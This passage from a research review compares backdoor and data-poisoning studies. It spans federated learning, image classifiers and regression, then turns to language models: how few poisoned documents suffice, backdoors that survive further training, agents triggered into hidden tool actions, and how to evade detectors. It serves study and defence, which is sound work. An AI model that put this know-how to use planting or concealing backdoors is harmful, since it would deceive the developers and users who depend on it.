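Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP with one dishonest participant out of four, and it reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 76.6% to 74.9%. When three of eight participants were dishonest, the attack success rate stayed between 2% and 18% across five datasets. An adaptive attacker tried to teach the autoencoder that the trigger also belongs with other classes. This raised the success rate against VFLIP only slightly and greatly weakened the backdoor when there was no defense.

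VFLIP assumes that fewer than half of the participants are dishonest, so it isn't designed for two parties. If two embeddings don't fit together, there is no third to show which one is false. With only two participants, the published voting rule can't flag anyone, because it requires more than one vote and each participant can receive only one.

### The cost of removing a partner

Dropping a suspected partner would disable a backdoor whose trigger comes only from that partner, but it would also damage a model that relies on every embedding.

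*Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties* (2023) measures how much accuracy a two-party model loses on CIFAR-10 when one party leaves. Accuracy was 74.53% with both parties and fell to 51.24% when the second party left and the first replaced the missing embedding with zeros. That is worse than the 62.84% the first party would have reached by training alone from the start, an option that an insurer with no features of its own wouldn't have.

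The insurer can prepare for this by training a model that can make predictions from any subset of the partners. *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (Valdeira, Wang and Chi, 2024) presents a method for doing so. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy by 19.3% when each of four blocks of features was available half the time, and by 9.5% even when all of them were available. The insurer has to choose this kind of training before it suspects anyone. It could then drop a suspect without starting over, though it would still lose the information in that partner's data.

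Rejecting single embeddings is less drastic, but false alarms add up across partners. If the insurer checks 16 partners separately, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and the errors are independent, then

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$$

of clean clients trigger at least one alarm.

### Nine attacks in the same setup

The studies of these attacks and defenses used different models, training settings and datasets, so their results are hard to compare. Most also created artificial participants by cutting ordinary images into pieces. Zhao and colleagues built BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks and eight defenses under common conditions. It includes five datasets whose features naturally come from separate sources, and CIFAR-10 for comparison with earlier work.

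The benchmark's "accuracy" is macro-F1, which averages a score for each class, so small classes count as much as large ones. A class's score is high only if the model finds most of its members and rarely assigns other samples to it. The attack success rate is also an average over classes and includes samples that already belong to the target class. If the trigger has no effect, the rate is therefore about one divided by the number of classes, as the last column shows.

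| Dataset | Parties | Classes | Accuracy, no attack | Lowest accuracy under attack | Range of attack success | Success if the trigger has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 76.5% | 71.5% | 10.0–92.0% | 10% |
| Satellite (images) | 16 | 4 | 66.8% | 53.4% | 7.9–100% | 25% |
| KUHAR (movement data) | 2 | 18 | 62.9% | 12.4% | 0.04–72.1% | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 3 | 5 | 43.9% | 26.2% | 20.4–98.8% | 20% |
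| Vehicle (vehicle records) | 2 | 3 | 83.5% | 83.6% | 33.3–96.2% | 33.3% |
| NUSWIDE (photos with tags) | 5 | 2 | 78.4% | 78.0% | 49.9–99.97% | 50% |

No attack worked well on every dataset. One succeeded 99.15% of the time on NUSWIDE but only 6.76% on KUHAR, barely above the rate for a trigger with no effect.

VILLAIN caused the largest loss of accuracy, 50.5 points on KUHAR, but its trigger worked only 0.04% of the time. BackSplitVFL had the highest success rate on that dataset, 72.1%, and lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. Large losses on KUHAR therefore often came from attacks that disrupted training without planting a working backdoor.

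Success also depended on the target class. On Satellite, nearly all attacks worked best when the target was the largest class. When BackSplitVFL tried to plant a trigger for every class at once, it succeeded 100% of the time for the largest class and failed completely for the others. This matters because a partner who doesn't know what the insurer is predicting can't choose a useful target in advance.

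The accuracy of the attacker's information about labels also mattered. On Vehicle, making it 20% less accurate could reduce the success of an attack called LFBA by more than 25%. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with perfect labels. Another attack, BAEVFL, fell from 100% success on Vehicle to 0% after one more pass through the training data, then returned to 100% two passes later. A published success rate could therefore depend on when the researchers stopped training.

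Two dishonest parties on NUSWIDE helped each other if they had the same target and interfered with each other if they had different ones.

Small differences in setup may explain some of the low success rates. VILLAIN's 10.0% on CIFAR-10 means its trigger had no effect, while Hu, Chen and Wang measured 91.0% on the same dataset. Both studies used two parties and the same type of local model, optimizer and learning rate, but Hu, Chen and Wang used a final model with four layers instead of two and trained for 100 passes instead of 50. This supports the complaint that published results depend heavily on configuration. A low rate in BVBench therefore does not prove that an attack is harmless. Partners normally agree on the model design before training, so a real attacker might be able to adapt to it.

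### How visible the attacks were

Using the size score alone, Zhao and colleagues detected effective attacks with a ROC-AUC near 1.0 and attacks that mostly failed with a ROC-AUC of 0.6 to 0.7. BackSplitVFL was easy to detect even though it limits the size of altered embeddings, because it sets the limit at the largest norm found among clean embeddings. Almost no clean embedding is that large, so an altered one near the limit has a score close to zero, and a threshold at the 99th percentile catches it.

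The researchers scored each embedding in two ways, by comparing it with training embeddings of the same true class and by comparing it with all training embeddings. The ROC-AUC values from the two methods had a correlation of up to 0.98, so an insurer may lose little by not having labels at prediction time. This is probably because the effective attacks produced embeddings that were large compared with either set. Labels would matter more against an attacker who sent embeddings of normal size that belonged to the wrong class.

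These results appear to conflict with the plot in which VILLAIN's embeddings were close to clean ones. However, the plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and doesn't reliably preserve the embeddings' size, so a difference in their norms may not be visible in it. VILLAIN may also behave differently in the two setups, given how much its success rate differed between them.

None of the nine attacks was designed to evade this particular score, so the high ROC-AUC values were measured only against attackers who didn't expect it. The insurer also has to set a threshold from training data that may contain poisoned samples. Suppose 3% of a partner's training embeddings carry a trigger and are larger than all the clean ones. New embeddings with the trigger will then fall somewhere in the top 3%. The ROC-AUC is still 1.0, but a threshold at the 99th percentile catches only about a third of the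 new embeddings with the trigger.

### Eight defenses

BVBench includes four defenses designed for vertical federated learning (VFLIP, UBD, VFLMonitor and GBD) and four general techniques, such as adding noise to the gradients that the insurer sends back. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced GBD in *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*. GBD examines how the model responds to a sample and how strongly the sample is connected to the target label. They reported high detection accuracy on tables and images.

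A good defense should keep accuracy high on clean samples, make the trigger ineffective and restore the correct prediction for samples that contain it. The table shows the results for KUHAR and NUSWIDE, averaged over the nine attacks. "Recovered" is the accuracy on samples with the trigger.

| Defense | KUHAR: accuracy | Attack success | Recovered | NUSWIDE: accuracy | Attack success | Recovered |
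|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 20.5% | 27.2% | 78.1% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| VFLIP | 0.31% | 6.2% | 0.32% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| VFLMonitor | 26.2% | 7.1% | 16.2% | 76.7% | 60.1% | 73.2% |
| UBD | 50.6% | 21.5% | 28.5% | 76.9% | 72.5% | 59.0% |
| GBD | 60.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% | 74.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient pruning | 58.9% | 20.1% | 27.3% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 53.2% |
| Gradient noise | 40.9% | 15.7% | 22.2% | 75.9% | 54.4% | 71.6% |
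| Embedding normalization | 57.5% | 13.6% | 37.2% | 76.7% | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Embedding dropout | 27.0% | 17.2% | 17.9% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 54.8% |

On KUHAR and NUSWIDE, the trigger stopped working under VFLIP because the model had stopped distinguishing between samples. On KUHAR, VFLIP reduced attack success from 20.48% to 6.18%, more than any other defense, but left accuracy at only 0.31%. With 18 classes, a model that gave every sample the same label would have an attack success rate of 5.6%, and if that label belonged to 3% of the samples, its macro-F1 would be about 0.3%. On NUSWIDE, attack success under VFLIP was exactly 50%, and accuracy was the same with and without the trigger, which is also consistent with a model that gives every sample the same label.

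By contrast, VFLIP kept most of the original accuracy in its own tests. VFLIP assumes that most parties are honest, which fails on KUHAR because it has only two parties, but NUSWIDE has five. Zhao and colleagues generally kept the settings from the original papers or from CIFAR-10, because a defender can't tune a defense against an unknown attack. That is reasonable for a detection threshold, but an insurer can measure accuracy on clean data without knowing the attack, and would presumably notice before deploying its model that it had become useless.

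GBD kept accuracy on KUHAR at 60.0%, but attack success was still 15.2%. No defense did well on all three measures across the datasets, and most failed to restore correct predictions. On Vehicle, VFLMonitor lowered attack success from 73.68% to 29.03%, below the level for an ineffective trigger. But its accuracy was only 31.79% on the attacked samples, compared with 62.52% on clean ones. An insurer using such a defense might no longer give an unsuitable client the approval the attacker wanted, but could still give many clients a wrong answer.

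Results were more encouraging on NUSWIDE. Gradient noise and embedding normalization each brought attack success to within about five percentage points of 50%, the level for an ineffective trigger, and restored most correct predictions. Both techniques were unreliable on other datasets. On PTB-XL, gradient noise reduced accuracy from 41.9% to 14.2%.

Averages also hid uneven protection. On Satellite, VFLIP cut attack success to below 10% for three classes but raised it for the largest class. A model that assigned nearly everything to the largest class would produce the same pattern. When two dishonest parties had different targets, some defenses suppressed one attack and made the other more successful. They gave little protection when both parties had the same target.

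### Defining stealth by what the defender knows

Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should define stealth by what the defender can observe. An attack's designers can always choose a limit that their attack satisfies, such as BackSplitVFL's maximum norm, but meeting that limit doesn't make the attack stealthy if the insurer can see the difference. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring stealth in the embeddings, because both the attacker and the defender can access them. A definition should be strict enough that altered embeddings are indistinguishable from clean ones, and an attacker should be able to check in advance whether an attack meets it.

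The last requirement is harder to meet when the defender compares the partners' embeddings with each other. An attacker can calculate how unusual its own embeddings are, but it can't check whether they fit those of the other partners. The insurer may therefore find an embedding suspicious even though the attacker considered it stealthy.

The argument about the defender's knowledge is convincing, but the size score is only one possible check. If researchers treated it as the definition of stealth, attackers could design embeddings to pass it, as they did with tests on graph statistics. Results would be more informative if researchers reported which reference data, labels and other partners' embeddings the defender had, because an insurer that compares partners' embeddings might easily detect an attack that it would miss by checking each one alone.

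Zhao and colleagues argue that a practical defender has no verified clean embeddings and doesn't know how many partners are dishonest or which classes they target. By this standard, all four specialized defenses are impractical, because each relies explicitly or implicitly on clean reference embeddings. The standard seems too strict for an insurer that could verify a few hundred records with a trusted partner, but it fits one that has to take every partner's data on trust.

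The study covers only neural networks and tasks in which each sample has one label. Vertical systems that use decision trees or other protocols may behave differently. The study also doesn't propose a new practical attack or defense. Zhao and colleagues consider all nine attacks impractical today because of the knowledge they require, but they warn that this doesn't mean vertical systems are well protected.

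## Whether staying hidden makes an attack weaker

Staying hidden does not necessarily weaken an attack, because a model may learn from a smaller change than a detector can find. Researchers often assume a trade-off between stealth and strength, since changing less gives the detector less to find but also gives the model less to learn. This assumes that the detector and the model respond to the same change at about the same point. If a model learns a backdoor from 20 poisoned samples and the detector needs 200 to find it, an attacker can use 50 and avoid detection without weakening the attack.

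Results from collaborative training give some support to the argument that staying hidden makes an attack weaker. Effective attacks on embeddings stood out more clearly by their size than attacks that mostly failed. In the FedGraph experiments, poisoning fewer samples reduced the attacks' success far more than it improved their stealth.

### Too much poison and too little

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) tested the argument on image classifiers. According to the paper, a backdoor is easy to detect if the attacker inserts too many poisoned images and easy to remove if the attacker inserts too few. A developer can remove a backdoor without finding it first, so if repair lowers accuracy only slightly, the developer can repair every model as a precaution.

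Their developer has the finished model and a small set of trusted images with correct labels. To repair the model, the developer trains a copy of it on those images to minimize

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda_S \cdot \text{similarity} + \lambda_P\,\|\theta^* - \tilde{\theta}\|_2$$

The first term keeps the copy accurate. The second measures how closely the copy's internal representation of the classes aligns with the original's, so minimizing it pushes the two apart. The third keeps the copy's parameters $\theta^*$ near the original parameters $\tilde{\theta}$. Training on the trusted images preserves the model's ability to do the ordinary task, but nothing does the same for the backdoor.

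To detect a backdoor, the developer searches, class by class, for a pattern that makes the original model predict that class but doesn't make the repaired copy misclassify inputs. Even clean models misclassify inputs that contain certain patterns, and a search on the original model alone often finds one of those patterns instead of the trigger. The repaired copy shares most of these weaknesses, so comparing the two models helps rule them out.

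The table shows how well this check separated poisoned models from clean ones. In the attacks with correct labels, the attacker added the trigger only to images already in the target class.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success | ROC-AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
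| ImageNet, wrong labels | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, wrong labels | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the number of mislabeled poisoned images from 5 to 20 out of 50,000 made the backdoor nearly perfect and the model much easier to flag, as the argument predicts. The detector did not improve beyond that. Its ROC-AUC was 0.76 with 50 images, so an attacker who had already inserted 20 could add more with little extra risk from this detector. Each added image would still give someone inspecting the training data more to find.

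Attacks with similar success rates can also differ in how visible they are. On CIFAR-10, poisoning with five wrongly labeled images and with 750 correctly labeled ones gave similar success rates, but the detector was close to guessing in one case and fairly good in the other. On ImageNet, an attack about as visible as the five-image one succeeded only 3% of the time.

Extra poison made repair slightly harder on CIFAR-10, where repair lowered accuracy by about 1% after 10 poisoned images and nearly 2% after 2,000. Repair with 500 trusted images, equal to 1% of the training set, reduced the success rates of all six published attacks in the comparison to 4% or less. On ImageNet, trusted images equal to 1% of the training set left three of the attacks with success rates between 20% and 48%. Reducing all six to 5% or less required 2.5%, about 31,000 images. The accuracy loss never exceeded 2%,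 but Lukas and Kerschbaum had set that limit in advance and stopped any repair that went past it.

A developer needs both detection and repair, because some attacks defeat only one of them. One attack on ImageNet succeeded 46% of the time, and the detector did little better than guessing (ROC-AUC 0.55), but repair with 2.5% trusted data cut the attack's success rate to 2%. With CLIP, a larger model trained on images and captions, the detector found backdoors reliably, but repair with 1% trusted data failed against most of them, and removing them completely could lower accuracy by up to 8%.

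Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed two attacks against their own repair method, and both survived it even with 5% trusted data. One only poisoned the data and kept a success rate of at least 35%, but it was easy to detect. The other kept a success rate of at least 75% and was harder to detect, with a ROC-AUC of at most 0.66, but it required control of the training process. They found no attack through data alone that was both hard to remove and hard to detect.

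This is decent evidence of a trade-off for the attacks they tried against a developer with trusted data. However, half of the models in the detection tests were poisoned. Where poisoned models are rare, most alarms would be false, as in the earlier example with 250 altered samples in a million.

### When a larger change adds nothing

Making a trigger smaller weakens the attack only below a certain size. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies models that learn to drive by imitating recorded actions. The attacker added a red square to the corner of 5% of the frames labeled "gas", in widths from 1 to 96 pixels. The attacker's control over the model leveled off at a width of about 5 pixels, and the result was the same at a poison rate of 20%. Larger squares were probably easier to notice, with no added effect.

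Shrinking the square from 50 pixels to 5 does not weaken the attack. But a second kind of patch, with a less distinct pattern, gave the attacker weaker and more variable control at the same poison rate.

A backdoor can also become easier or harder to detect while staying effective. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied what it calls training intensity, which combines the poison rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Intensity strongly affected how hard the backdoors were to detect, yet most published evaluations use only moderate default settings. The least intense version used little poison and a low learning rate, and training stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. An attacker who trains the model can choose all of these settings, but one who only supplies data controls just the poison rate.

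### A backdoor at the top of a flat peak

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a theoretical counterexample, in which an attack keeps its full strength while the signal for one kind of detector vanishes. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, a method that also serves as a model of very wide neural networks. It predicts by adding up the training examples' influence on a new input, and each example's influence depends on how similar it is to that input. The main result uses this measure of similarity:

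$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose an attacker inserts $m$ nearly identical samples with the same wrong label $y$, and a triggered input later arrives at a distance $r$ from this cluster. Granziol assumes that the cluster dominates the model's response there. The poison then changes the output by

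$$\Delta f = y \cdot \frac{m}{n\lambda + m} \cdot e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and $\lambda$ the strength of regularization. At first the effect grows in proportion to $m$, and then it levels off.

The detector in question looks for directions in which a small change to the input makes the model's loss curve sharply, since a backdoor can create such a direction. The part of the curvature that the poison adds, $\Lambda$, equals the square of the output's slope at the triggered input. Differentiating the bell-shaped factor in $\Delta f$ multiplies it by $r/\ell^2$, apart from the sign, so

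$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

With $\ell = 1$ and an effect of 0.9, the curvature is $0.25 \times 0.81 = 0.20$ at $r = 0.5$ and $0.0025 \times 0.81 = 0.002$ at $r = 0.05$. The attack is equally strong in both cases, but the signal is a hundred times weaker in the second. The output is bell-shaped around the poisoned cluster, so near the top it is high but almost level. If ordinary data produced a curvature of 0.05, the detector could notice the attack at $r = 0.5$ but would miss it at $r = 0.05$.

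For a fixed $r$, the formula does describe a trade-off. Halving the effect to 0.45 cuts the curvature by three quarters, from 0.20 to 0.05, so the attacker gains proportionally more in stealth than it loses in strength.

$r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned training samples. Both contain the trigger, so $r$ can be small even when the edit is large. If an attacker pasted a large red square on a photograph before training and again on the same photograph afterward, $r$ would be zero, although anyone could see the square.

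In a neural network, the relevant distance is between internal representations, and training tends to pull samples with the same label together. Granziol measured these distances on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1%. For images from the nine other classes, the average representation was 5.1 to 6.2 units from the center of the target class without the trigger, and 1.1 to 1.8 units with it. The trigger moved the representations toward the target class but not all the way to its center, and Granziol doesn't calculate how much the remaining distance affects the theory.

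The result also applies only to detectors that rely on curvature. The theory assumes a tight cluster of mislabeled samples, and a defender with the training data could look for such a cluster directly. FILTER makes this kind of check when it searches for almost identical embeddings.

In experiments with 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks became effective at poison rates too low for the trigger to appear in the direction of greatest curvature. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls this range a "twilight zone". Another test used a slight warping of the whole image as the trigger. People find this harder to see than a patch, but the curvature check detected it more easily, even at a poison rate of 0.1%. Granziol describes that comparison as anecdotal, but it suggests that a program can easily detect some triggers that people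 struggle to see.

Granziol's defense adds a penalty for steep slopes to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\nabla_x \text{loss}\|^2$$

This has much the same effect as increasing $\ell$, which makes it harder for an attack to be both strong and invisible. Granziol proves that the penalty also worsens the model's fit to its training data. The table shows results at a poison rate of 2%, with the training images randomly cropped and flipped.

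| Passes through the data | Penalty $\kappa$ | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 90 | 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 90 | 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 450 | 10,000 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 450 | 30,000 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 450 | 100,000 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly disabled the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points compared with the weakest. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 of those points but raised the attack's success rate from 6.6% to 70.7%. Granziol writes that combining the penalty with cropping makes networks immune to data poisoning, which seems too strong given these figures.

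### More points, each less unusual

In *Pick your Poison*, the attacker hides by inserting less poison. An attacker can also insert more poison and make each sample less conspicuous. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studies this option for regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. The attacker wants to increase the model's overall error, so the attack doesn't use a trigger.

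They score an attack by

$$\alpha \cdot \text{damage} - (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{detection risk}$$

Damage is the model's mean squared error on clean data. Detection risk depends on how far the poisoned points lie from the line that fits the clean data. For a single point at a distance $e$ from that line, it is proportional to

$$(e^2 - \sigma^2)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of clean points around the line. The risk is zero for a point one standard deviation away, where plenty of clean points also lie. At three standard deviations it is 64 times as high as on the line itself.

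Dividing damage and detection risk each by a reference value makes $\alpha$ reflect how much the attacker cares about damage. Without this step, detection risk far outweighed damage in a small example, and the poisoned points changed from obvious outliers at $\alpha = 1$ to ordinary-looking points at $\alpha = 0.6$, with nothing in between.

The experiments used data on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. For the same number of poisoned points, attacks with a lower $\alpha$ did less damage to an undefended model. Stealth therefore weakened the attack, but it weakened the defenses more. At $\alpha = 0.1$, where the attacker cares mostly about stealth, most defenses left the model with a larger error than no defense, even though the attacker hadn't tailored the poison to any of them.

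TRIM, a defense against data poisoning, repeatedly keeps the points that the current model fits best and retrains on those. Once enough poison has shifted the fitted line, the clean points can be the ones that fit badly, so TRIM removes them. In a synthetic example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given the exact number to remove.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers can compensate for weaker points by adding more of them. This is realistic if the data come from thousands of sensors with the same security flaw, because hacking one more takes almost no extra effort. It is less realistic if each false record needs its own forged document.

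This advice seems to contradict Lukas and Kerschbaum's warning against too much poison because the two studies held different things fixed. Lukas and Kerschbaum kept the trigger the same and varied the number of images, while Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also varied how unusual each point was. Using ten times as many samples, each a tenth as distinct, does not change Pichler and colleagues' bound on detection. Whether the attacker benefits depends on how much damage each inconspicuous sample still does.

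The same paper introduces a defense called BayesClean. It fits a regression model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat{\beta}^{-1} + x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the line. BayesClean rejects points that lie more than a fixed number of standard deviations $\sigma_*$ from the mean. Poison that doesn't fit the clean pattern raises the estimated noise, which widens the accepted band. This makes the defense less likely to discard clean points as the poisoned share grows. Unlike most of its competitors, BayesClean needs neither trusted data nor a guess at how many points to reject.

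BayesClean helped most when more than roughly 20% to 30% of the points were poisoned, including when the attacker cared about stealth. When few points were poisoned, it did about as well as the alternatives. DUTI, an older method that uses a small trusted dataset, also did well, except on house prices. All the defenses protected linear models better than neural networks.

### A fixed number of documents

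An attacker can't poison 20% or more of a large language model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that growing datasets don't protect a model from a simple backdoor. They would if the model needed a fixed share of poisoned text to learn the backdoor, because the attacker would have to write more text as the dataset grew.

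The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The researchers measured the rise in perplexity after the trigger and counted an increase of 50 as noticeable. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in all the models.

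The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same share for both models, poisoning the largest would have required about 5,400 documents.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Similarly, when they fine-tuned a finished model with 8 billion parameters, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that switched off the model's refusals.

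In Granziol's formula, the effect of the poison depends on $m/(n\lambda + m)$, where $m$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n$ is the size of the dataset, and $\lambda$ is the regularization strength. As the dataset grows, only the share $m/n$ matters if $\lambda$ stays fixed, while only the number $m$ matters if the developer weakens regularization so that $n\lambda$ stays fixed. Language models don't follow this formula, but whether $\lambda$ stays fixed also determined whether the stability bound shrank with more data.

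*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, in this case for a backdoor that made an AI agent carry out hidden actions with its software tools. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on one model with 4 billion parameters. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no run reached a success rate of 90%, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most backdoors either took hold or had roughly even odds of doing so, depending on the random seed. Adding more poisoned examples didn't strengthen a backdoor that had already taken hold.

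In this setting, the backdoor tended to appear abruptly once there was enough poison, rather than strengthening gradually as more was added. Near that threshold, an attacker who removes a few examples to avoid detection could lose the whole backdoor, and the training loss can't be used to predict whether a given run will produce one.

The clean examples also helped keep the backdoors hidden. In runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With more poisoned than clean examples, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger too, so ordinary testing could reveal the attack. In *Pick your Poison*, by contrast, too much poison made a model stand out in a specialized check but hardly changed its normal accuracy.

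Diluting poisoned examples with clean ones can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a small set of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor. When they added clean examples with the same task and format, the same poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor. This happened in both language models and an image classifier. They explain that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behavior, while clean examples share every feature except the trigger and so isolate it. A defender who tests suspicious examples by training on them separately could therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

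### What remained after further training

Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor at the end of the first stage of training, which uses general text. Developers normally train a model further before they release it. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that survived three further stages of clean training. With a file path as the trigger and a poison rate of 0.1%, their largest model still issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and its benchmark scores were nearly unchanged. The success rate in a single try was 50.9%. If every prompt had that chance, almost all would have produced the command within 32 tries, so about 7% of prompts must have had a much lower chance than the rest.

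The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of a file path. It worked at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts, and in 1.8% of single tries. Both versions left benchmark scores equally intact, so in this case the weaker attack was no better hidden from ordinary tests.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poison rate for the rare string, with one training run per rate:

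| Poison rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The success rate at 0.1% is higher than the 10.5% above because 10.5% is the average of three runs, which ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. With so much variation, the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% means little, but the drop from 20.0% is large enough to suggest that using less poison weakened this backdoor considerably.

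At the lowest rate, the attacker inserted 2,500 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor at every model size. The two results are compatible, since producing gibberish is probably easier to learn than issuing one exact command, and the command also had to survive three more stages of training. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. The "near-constant number" is best understood as applying to one kind of behavior, measured at one point in training.

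The studies also differ on how model size affects attacks. Souly and colleagues found that attacks worked about equally well on small and large models. Hu and colleagues found that success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, whereas Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more. This difference could explain both results if larger models learn more from each poisoned document and additional clean text slightly weakens the poison's effect.

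Hu and colleagues' study offers a plausible counterexample to the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness. They tried two designs for the poisoned documents, and the one they consider harder to filter out worked on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the other. However, they inferred the difference in detectability from what a filter could look for and didn't report a measured detection rate.

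### Hidden from which check

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because "hidden" means something different in each.

| Study | What "hidden" means | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and Kerschbaum | A detector can't tell the model from a clean one | Lower success and easier removal |
| Granziol | Little curvature at the triggered input | None, if the input is close enough to the poison |
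| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Poisoned points lie close to clean ones | Less damage per point |
| Souly and colleagues | Normal behavior without the trigger | None as clean data grew |
| Hu and colleagues | Normal benchmark scores and no commands without the trigger | None visible at a 0.1% poison rate |

The two studies of language-model pretraining show that a model with a backdoor can still perform normally, which is only one part of stealth. Neither measured how many poisoned documents a filter would catch. Individual documents can be conspicuous even when they make up a tiny share of the data. A quality filter may easily recognize text that teaches a model to write gibberish, while commands in ordinary-looking prose would be harder to filter.

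Lukas and Kerschbaum found that attacks on larger image models were harder to remove but easier to detect. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with the size of language models. If the image result also held for language models, the backdoors in larger models would be easier to detect after training. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, and the image result comes from only two kinds of model, the larger of which was poisoned by fine-tuning instead of by training from scratch.
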